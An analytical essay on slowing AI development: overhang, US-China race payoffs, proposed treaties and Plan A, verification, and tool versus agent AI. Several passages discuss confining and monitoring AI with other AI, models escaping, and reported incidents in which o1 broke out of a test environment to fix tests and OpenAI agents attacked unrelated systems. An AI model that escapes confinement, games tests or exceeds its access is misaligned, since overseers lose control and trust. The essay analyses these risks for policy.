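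A hardware overhang builds up when companies keep acquiring chips that they aren't allowed to use for larger training runs. If the limit suddenly ended, they could use all of the chips at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists four questions that bear on how serious this is: whether a company that resumes training catches up to where it would have been or only returns to its old rate of progress, whether the limit ends gradually or abruptly, how AI progress affects further AI progress, and how bad delayed but rapid progress would be.

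The size of the overhang also depends on the length of the delay. If available computing power doubled every year, a two-month delay would leave companies with about 12% more of it at the same stage of research than they would have had without the delay. A ten-year halt would leave them with about a thousand times as much. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to long moratoriums but a weak one to the short delays that a single country is likely to impose. A compute cap reduces waste by keeping chips busy with customers' work, but companies could move those chips back to research as soon as the cap ended, so the cap should rise in steps.

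Racing can also make progress dangerously abrupt. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that investing more to develop advanced AI sooner would probably increase the maximum speed of later progress, and that a pause that mainly held back software improvements would have a similar effect. Anyone who fears a sudden jump in capabilities has reason to be wary of both.

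The possible shift to military work is harder to address. If a government restricted companies but exempted its armed forces, researchers and chips might move into secret programmes with less outside scrutiny. Pacing encourages this less than a ban does, because companies could still develop and sell AI. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which would make big military projects hard to hide from a regulator with authority over them. But few civilian regulators have that authority, so a domestic law would have to cover government projects explicitly.

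### Too little to matter?

Häggström thinks Amodei's pacing is far too modest. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop. After reading Amodei's second essay, he raised the 50 km/h to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that if AI passes beyond human control after six more generations, six 14-day waits will give humanity 84 more days.

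That figure assumes that research stops completely during each wait. Research would continue with older models, so the real delay would probably be shorter, which strengthens his criticism. Häggström also objects that Amodei wants a 60–90-day wait but will not adopt one unless competitors do the same. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it, and that Anthropic could abandon the project altogether.

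His criticism of the 14-day wait is convincing, but it is much weaker against pacing in general. A strict compute cap might gain about four times as much time as his 84 days. In a hypothetical example from the AI Futures Project, domestic regulation cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%, though the group is highly uncertain about the real numbers. At those figures, regulation would be far better than racing but still extremely dangerous. The group's members would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement during the pause, because they expect that making the risk very small will take many years. They think one country acting alone can gain at most a year or so before foreign competitors catch up.

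## Slowing development across rival countries

A US law can slow American AI companies, but their Chinese competitors would be free to carry on. Many defenders of racing conclude that slowing down is not a real option, because another country would take the lead and restraint would only change who wins the race.

### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and slowing down. Let losing control of AI be worth 0 to both countries and winning the race alone be worth 100 to the winner. Falling behind is worth 20, and slowing down together is worth 80 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth (100 + 20)/2 = 60. These values are hypothetical. If nobody ever loses control of AI, the payoffs are as follows, with the US payoff first:

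| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 80, 80 | 20, 100 |
| US races | 100, 20 | 60, 60 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 100 rather than 80 if China slows, and 60 rather than 20 if China races. The same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 60, although both would prefer the 80 they would get by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

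Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not a classic arms race, in which one side can at least in theory get ahead and win. The winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself, so a country that rushes can lose by doing so.

Suppose a country that races alone has a 30% chance of losing control of its AI, and that the chance rises to 40% if both race. For simplicity, slowing down together carries no such risk. The payoffs become:

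| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 80, 80 | 14, 70 |
| US races | 70, 14 | 36, 36 |

Now neither country wants to race if the other slows, because slowing gives it 80 and racing gives it 70. But if one races, the other does better by racing too, because 36 is more than 14. This is a coordination problem, in which slowing together and racing together are both stable. With these numbers, a country should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 69% likely to do the same.

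The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when a country racing alone has more than a 20% risk of losing control, because racing is then worth less on average than slowing together. It would still be a prisoner's dilemma at the 10% risk of extinction that many experts estimate. The threshold depends on how much better it is to win than to share. If slowing together were worth 95% as much as winning, the threshold would be 5%.

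Grace suggests that AI could even be "the exact opposite of a race", where caution is each party's own best choice. In the example, this happens if the risk when both countries race is above about 77%. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more safely than someone else who might also sprint.

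An enforceable agreement would help whether the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to leave a country worse off for cheating, while in a coordination problem it only has to assure each country that the other is complying. If inspectors detected cheating early enough for the other country to catch up, the cheating country would gain no lasting lead and would start a race that both would rather avoid.

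### When the rival is an authoritarian state

Dario Amodei supports pacing but rejects a pause, partly because, as he put it in November 2026, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the game, this concern lowers the value of falling behind. If losing to an authoritarian state were as bad as losing control of AI, a mutual race would be worth 30, and the United States would need to be 75% confident of Chinese restraint instead of 69%. Slowing together would still be the best outcome. His premise is therefore a strong reason not to slow down on trust alone, but a weak reason to reject a joint slowdown that both countries can verify.

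The argument is stronger if slowing together is a bad outcome because it would give an authoritarian government an equal share of a very powerful technology. If that reduced the value of slowing together to 60 for the United States, racing while China slowed down would look better until the risk of losing control passed 40%. Much of the disagreement is about whether lasting authoritarian power or AI that nobody controls is the greater danger.

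The country that is ahead also has more to give up. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a rival proposal, points out that an enforced tie would favour China because China is behind. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

The Chinese government may not be racing to build general AI. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy instead. But those aims could change, and whatever the government intends, Chinese companies are close behind US ones.

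### How long one country can slow down alone

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. More recent estimates are similar or shorter. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Comparisons of public models leave out any stronger systems that companies keep to themselves.

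The American lead in hardware appears larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A rival may need more time to catch up than the number of months it is behind. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind takes about a year. Even so, a domestic compute cap that delayed American companies by a year could use up their whole lead. Slowing down for longer would require an international agreement, and one between only the United States and China would not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect developers elsewhere to catch up within a couple of years unless the agreement applies to them too.

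### Two proposed agreements

The most detailed proposals are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| More capable general AI | Halted | Allowed up to a shared ceiling that rises over time |
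| Training | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitored above 10<sup>22</sup> | Takes place in licensed data centres that both countries audit |
| Chips | Groups larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in monitored facilities | All new chips and about 98.5% of existing ones go to licensed data centres |
| Expected length | Possibly decades | Until about 2040, or longer if safety requires it |

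The treaty's limits apply to the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

An H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, together they would take about four years to reach the banned level. Governments would find larger groups of chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors with physical access would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

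The treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do work that once took nearly 3,900. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor compliance through interviews and intelligence gathering.

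An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could take stronger action to disrupt a project if those failed. The restrictions might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.

Plan A starts with the small number of companies that design and make AI chips. Both governments would tell them to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to their factories. The governments would then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology for these sites would take one or two years to develop.

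Companies would keep training and selling AI, while the two countries raised the limit on capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause development at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these systems would then work on alignment inside data centres whose outside connections were so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors.

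The two proposals disagree most about this stage. Scher and colleagues call reliance on AI to solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble", since the first general AI systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be uncontrollable. Plan A relies mainly on confining the systems and less on their being aligned, which is a reasonable answer to this objection only if the confinement holds against AI as capable as the best human hackers.

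Plan A's supporters worry more about a halt that lasts too long. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before expiring in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. It also estimates that background risk would make further waiting harmful after decades, not centuries.

### If negotiations fail

The AI Futures Project hopes that an early pause would show China that the United States is serious, and Lifland would accept either agreement. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he favours Plan B, in which the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

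This fits the coordination game, in which each country should slow down if the other will and race if it won't. It also shows that failed talks need not lead to racing at full speed. But the opening pause would use up some of the lead that Plan B depends on. If China is only three to six months behind, a pause of several months could leave the United States with little room to go slowly afterward. Attempts to slow China could also make a later agreement harder to reach.

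### US–China talks in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow its development. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, suggests building on their November 2024 agreement about AI in nuclear command and control.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue's name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

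The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He had earlier said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centres. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026)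 reported that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

None of these commitments limits training or lets inspectors count chips, so neither proposed agreement is close to taking effect. Still, Scher and colleagues expect any treaty to begin with transparency and confidence-building. An incident channel and shared testing methods could be early steps toward that.

### Secret projects

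A country might sign an agreement but hide some of its chips. Plan A assumes that governments will fail to find about 1.5% of existing chips and that China will use its share of these to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The main reason is a shortage of computing power. In the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or a quarter of one percent of the world's total of around 200 million at the start of 2029. But better algorithms could make up for missing chips. A project with 1.5% of the original computing power could do the same work after less than four years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year and it had access to every advance. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress or keeping it secret.

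Open violations could happen faster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in existence might let a country abandon the treaty and build superintelligence before others could respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more, but the treaty leaves both in place so that people can keep using current AI. Plan A carries a greater risk of this because it lets the chip supply keep growing.

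### Accusations of cheating

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, notes that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. Plan A's supporters call it "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the countries would still have to trust the initial chip counts, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that monitoring may reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and the balance of power change.

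False alarms could be as dangerous as secret projects. Suppose the United States is 90% confident that China is complying. Each year, its monitoring has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if China is cheating and a 10% chance if it isn't. One alarm would reduce American confidence to about 53%, below the 69% needed to keep slowing down in the earlier example. Even if China never cheated, the chance of at least one alarm over ten years would be 65%.

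An agreement therefore needs a way to investigate accusations before either side responds by racing. Challenge inspections, which the draft treaty includes, could help. The new incident channel might let the two governments discuss an accusation, but they could not use it to check the facts.

### Controls that outlast their purpose

Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses, argues that the necessary surveillance would keep expanding. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he suggests that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. (The draft treaty bans training above this same level.) The chips needed for a given amount of computation have historically halved in price every two to three years. Even if a ban made them 11 times as expensive, they could return to their original price within about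 a decade.

Barnett thinks that stopping AI for more than a few decades might require a global police state, although he is uncertain. He warns that such a regime could damage societies long after it ended, citing political differences between eastern and western Germany that have persisted since reunification.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a successful company could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest keeping the authorities' powers narrow, requiring several countries to approve their use and making the process transparent. They agree that monitoring consumer computers would be undesirable and might not work, which is one reason they want to restrict research before ordinary computers become powerful enough to matter.

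The objection is much stronger against a halt of several decades than against a ten-year agreement. Inspecting large data centres and monitoring a limited number of specialists is intrusive, but far less so than watching everyone. Plan A's schedule is partly intended to finish the work before wider surveillance becomes necessary.

### A temporary pause that never ends

In 2023, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, so the estimate includes pauses that would eventually end.

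He says this could happen if governments banned AI outright, imposed rules so strict that they amounted to a ban, or kept extending a short pause. In 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident, and it became part of a permanent phase-out. Other moratoriums ended, including the one scientists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA research.

Barnett expects an AI pause to continue by default because developers may never be able to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. Governments might also be afraid to lift a long pause because of the hardware overhang. The draft treaty is vulnerable to both, since it calls for strong evidence of safety and could last for decades. Plan A is less vulnerable because the ceiling on capabilities rises during the agreement, but its final step to superintelligence still depends on solving alignment.

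He also argues that a pause would be hard to maintain, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. Measures that keep a pause from becoming permanent can also make it harder to maintain. A fixed end date would make a permanent pause less likely, but it would also encourage countries to prepare to race as the date approached. Regular votes to renew the agreement would keep the pause from becoming permanent by default, but each vote would give a dissatisfied government a chance to leave.

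Barnett accepts that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality and generally behaved well. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on unrelated computer systems weakens that reason, because the agents' understanding of what people want did not stop them from causing harm. But the attack does not show that catastrophe is imminent, so his argument still counts against a long halt for anyone who thinks the risk of losing control is low.

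## Narrow and tool AI in place of general AI

Halting general AI would also hold back the protection it might provide, unless other kinds of AI could provide that protection. Some critics of racing expect specialized systems, together with general ones kept firmly under human control, to deliver most of what people want from AI. If they are right, humanity could wait a long time for general AI and still get much of the protection.

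### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Narrow AI is built for one task or family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures, and needs retraining to do anything else. Tool AI is AI that people keep under their direction by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability. Most narrow AI is also tool AI, but tool AI can be general, such as a chatbot that answers questions on any subject and takes no other action.

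In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as the combination of three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without much human oversight, generality is the range of tasks a system can perform or learn, and intelligence is how well it performs them. People have all three, and Aguirre thinks that an AI system with all three at a high level could replace people entirely and escape their control. He therefore sees the most acute danger in systems that combine them. A system that lacks one of the properties is easier to manage. For instance, nobody can predict the moves of a top chess program, but it only plays chess.

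The table applies his definitions to four kinds of system.

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot based on GPT-4 | No | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Debatable |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under Aguirre's proposed rules, a system strong in one property might need a safety case before release. A system strong in two would also need registration and independent audits. A developer would need government approval before training a system strong in all three, and would have to give it an off switch that nobody could remove. The developer would also be liable for any harm the system caused, even if nobody had been careless.

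Coding agents are the hardest case. In 2025 Aguirre listed advanced coding assistants as examples of tool AI. Since then, companies have built coding agents on general models, and these agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. His definition of strong autonomy also covers any system that people could easily adapt to do long tasks alone. A chatbot that runs on the same model as a coding agent therefore belongs in the strictest category, even if its users only ask it questions.

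As a backstop, Aguirre would limit computation to 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running it. The training limit is about 50 times what he estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, and 1,000 times the level at which the draft treaty bans training. The running limit restricts how fast a system can work through a problem. By his rough estimate, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, needed about 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second to solve puzzles as quickly as a person. The totals include the computation behind any larger model used to train a smaller one, so developers cannot use that method to get around the limits.

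### How to get answers without creating an agent

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularized the distinction between tools and agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization. Both kinds of system calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays the result for a person to use or ignore. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one but doesn't drive the car.

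Karnofsky believed that programmers could usually separate calculation from action, even in a system with general intelligence, and leave out the action. The system would then have no aim of its own and no reason to deceive anyone. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them. This separation works well in software whose programmers write out each step. Developers of modern AI train a model instead. They can deny it access to the internet or other tools, but they cannot easily check what its internal calculations are aimed at.

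In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed replacing the single all-purpose AI system with a large collection of services. A superhuman translation service, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but each job would begin with a text and end with its translation. Training would reward the service for using all of that knowledge to translate well and efficiently, and would not reward plans that extend beyond the translation. Other services would develop and test new ones. The collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted without containing an all-purpose agent.

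Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". It is a way of organizing very powerful AI rather than doing without it, since he expects the collection as a whole to become superintelligent and to speed up AI research. A government that adopted Aguirre's limits on computing power might have to stop such a collection. Drexler also acknowledges that the services could help criminals or make dangerous agents easier to build.

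The most recent of these designs is Scientist AI, from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one part generates theories to explain its data and another uses them to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. Scientists could use it for research, and it could check the actions that AI agents propose. It might also help people design superintelligence more safely.

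Bengio's team believes that ordinary training gives AI systems goals nobody intended. Language models learn to imitate human writing, which expresses drives such as self-preservation, and then learn to produce whatever human raters approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid both problems. Before training, developers would relabel most text as a record of who claimed what. The model would then treat a sentence such as "I must not be shut down" as evidence that somebody wrote it, instead of as a pattern to continue.

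Training would also ignore the consequences of the system's predictions. If the system forecast an election result and the forecast swayed voters, training would not reward it for having been right. As a further precaution, the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist.

Separate software would query the predictor for the probability of a given harm with and without each answer, and would withhold any answer that raised the probability too much. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even with this filter. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare, and nothing in the training would reward them.

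This is the most rigorous of the three proposals, but it is still far from a working system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for relabelling the text without giving a finished method. Its guarantee also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and would add independent verification and operational controls.

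### What specialized systems have achieved

Aguirre argues that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI, because scientists with good AI tools can make the discoveries themselves. His best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that the organizers had kept secret. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. Decades of experiments had established the structures of around 100,000 proteins, and DeepMind has since published predictions for over 200 million.

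DeepMind's hurricane model has also produced large gains. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, through early September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms up to 30% better at five days than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. It had predicted their strength about as well. An extra day of warning is the kind of protective benefit that defenders of racing expect from AI, though hurricanes don't threaten human extinction.

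Predicting protein structures and storm tracks suits narrow AI because scientists have large records of past cases and a clear measure of success. Aguirre thinks developers could train a narrow system to outperform people at nearly any task this well defined. It can be hard to tell which tasks qualify. Driving, for example, requires broad knowledge of the world to handle rare situations safely, even though it looks like a single task.

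### What general models have achieved

In mathematics and cryptography, many of the strongest results of 2026 came from general models. Anthropic's Fable helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers (The Quantum Insider, 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*).

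One of the results in cryptography was directly protective. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum attack, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

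These results count against the claim that tool AI can provide nearly everything. The models that produced them are highly capable and general, and developers can easily turn them into autonomous agents, so Aguirre's rules would put them in the strictest category. Anyone who supports both his rules and this kind of work would have to show that weaker or more tightly limited models can produce the same results.

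The comparison is somewhat unfair to narrow AI because companies have spent far more on general models. Aguirre estimates that DeepMind trained AlphaFold with only 1/100,000 of the computing power used for GPT-4. A specialized code-breaking system might do as well as Claude if someone paid to build one. Aguirre also suggests a compromise: a developer could use half of a limited computing budget for general training and half for a specialty. The resulting system would be superhuman in one field and close to human level elsewhere.

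In his 2014 book, Bostrom objected that the economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that new tasks would appear before the software for the old ones was finished. Drexler's answer is to automate the development of new services. That could work, but a system that can quickly learn to do any new job already has much of the generality that narrow AI is supposed to avoid.

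### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if tool AI could provide most of the benefits, users might not be content with it. In 2016 the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons.

Human review limits how fast an AI system can work. If a person's review takes up half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. A trading firm that removes the person can go much faster. People may also become the weakest part of the process. In chess tournaments that allowed computer assistance, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

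Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system trained on a record of a robot arm's random movements would learn very little about picking up objects, because almost none of the movements would end in a successful grip. A system that can test its best attempt, see what went wrong and try again will improve much faster. Gwern adds that an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool.

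Commercial development has largely gone the way Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are building agents because their customers want them. It also argues that training a model to solve harder problems tends to make it act more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

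Tool AI could also lead people to hand over control a little at a time. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best way to reach a goal will consider every resource its owner has, and that the most useful of these may be the AI itself. It might therefore recommend putting itself in charge. The owner could refuse, but might find it hard to keep refusing advice that was usually right.

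Defenders of tool AI reply that Gwern compares the best agent with the best tool without estimating how large the difference is or considering safety. Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight can improve a design as well as slow it down.

How much oversight slows a project also depends on the work. Suppose a vaccine takes 300 days to design, test and manufacture, and people spend ten of those days reviewing the AI's suggestions. Removing the review would save only about 3% of the time. The pressure to use agents is much greater in trading or in defending a computer network, where seconds matter. Many of the benefits at issue in the debate about extinction would come from work more like vaccine development than trading.

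These replies weaken Gwern's argument but don't defeat it, because some people will want agents even where tools would be good enough. Karnofsky considered this in 2012 and thought that anyone willing to release an unsafe agent to gain power would also ignore advice on making it safe, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching one. Tool AI therefore depends on enforcement. Aguirre's liability rules would give companies a financial reason to leave out at least one of the three properties, but they would have no effect in a country that didn't adopt them.

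Scientist AI has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and telling it what happened. Anyone with unrestricted access to the system could easily write software to repeat those steps.

### Combined systems and weakening limits

Developers could also assemble a general system from narrow parts. Drexler regards a large enough set of connected services as a form of general AI, and he calls for more research on how to keep it from behaving like an agent. Aguirre welcomes such combinations as long as people can follow what the parts are doing and control the whole.

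His computing limits apply to the whole combination, so a company couldn't avoid them by splitting a large model into many small ones. But a combined system that stayed within the limits could still be general and highly capable. Only its lack of autonomy would then keep it out of the most dangerous category, and a company could make it autonomous by removing the requirement that a person approve the next step.

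Better algorithms would weaken the computing limits, as they would the limits in the draft treaty. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable AI, keeping AI at the same level would require governments to cut the training limit within five years to about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

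Aguirre accepts this. He would let an international agency lower the limits, and he expects that governments may eventually have to regulate what systems can do instead of how much computation they use. Lower limits would hurt general tools much more than narrow ones. Even a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would allow about 50,000 times the computation he attributes to AlphaFold.

### Small models with dangerous uses

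The small size of narrow models is a drawback when they can help someone build a weapon. A model that predicts how mutations change a virus could help scientists design a vaccine, or help an attacker design a virus that evades one. The model wouldn't need autonomy or generality, because the attacker would supply both. Aguirre says that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. His three properties help in judging the risk of losing control of AI, but they are a poor guide to the risk of misuse.

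Limits on computing would do little to stop this. Aguirre estimates that the 16 chips the draft treaty lets anyone own without monitoring could match the computation used to build AlphaFold in about seven hours. Even if his estimate were ten times too low, the chips would need only about three days. Governments would instead have to control particular models and the data used to train them.

Access controls are a better answer. A laboratory can run a virology model on its own computers and let only vetted researchers use it. *Keep The Future Human* warns that such controls stop working once a developer publishes a powerful model, because users can remove its safeguards, and it calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release. Without such restrictions, replacing general AI with narrow AI could lower AI risk but raise background risk.

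### Which protection needs general AI

Protection against a known danger often depends on well-defined tasks, such as predicting the shape of a viral protein or looking for unusual patterns in disease records. These tasks don't require general abilities. Narrow AI has produced measured results on work like this, and general AI would mainly add speed.

Finding flaws in codes and software is harder to classify. General models are the best at it so far, but people can check each discovery before acting on it, so the model doesn't have to act on its own. A few experts using a general model under supervision could get much of this benefit. There would still be some risk, because the model could escape or be stolen. Blocking an attack on a network within seconds does require autonomy, but a narrow program can act autonomously without being able to do much else.

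General AI is hardest to replace where nobody can define the task in advance. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would help states avoid war and protect humanity from technologies that don't exist yet. Developers have no large record of averted nuclear wars to train a narrow system on, and nobody can collect data on an unknown technology. But general models have not shown that they can do these things either, so the protective benefits that most need general AI have the least evidence behind them.

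## Building defensive technology first

Societies can sometimes reduce a danger by changing the order in which technologies arrive, even if they can't prevent any of them. For example, Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that nothing required people to start crossing oceans before they had vaccines. If vaccines had come first, the Americas could have avoided the massive epidemics that followed European contact.

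### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technology development means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), arguing that governments probably can't stop people from developing a profitable technology but can influence how soon it arrives. In biotechnology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

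*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into guidance for governments and research funders. It distinguishes technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. The last column of the table applies these categories to AI.

| Category | Effect | Example | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | Engineered pathogens | Systems that could escape human control |
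| Safety | Modifies a risky technology to make it safer | Coded locks on nuclear weapons | Alignment methods |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without modifying its source | Vaccines | Software that finds and repairs security flaws |
| Substitute | Offers similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels | Narrow AI in place of general AI |

Replacing general AI with narrow AI is only one form of differential technology development. Many defences don't involve AI, and differential development would hold back some narrow AI, such as models that help design more dangerous viruses.

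The approach also differs from slowing all technology. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 14, leaving people exposed for four years. Halving the speed of all research would delay the weapon but lengthen the exposure to eight years, while doubling the speed would shorten it to two. Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2002 to argue for getting superintelligence early, because it would shorten the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. But bringing only the defence forward by four years would close the gap, and that might be possible without superintelligence.

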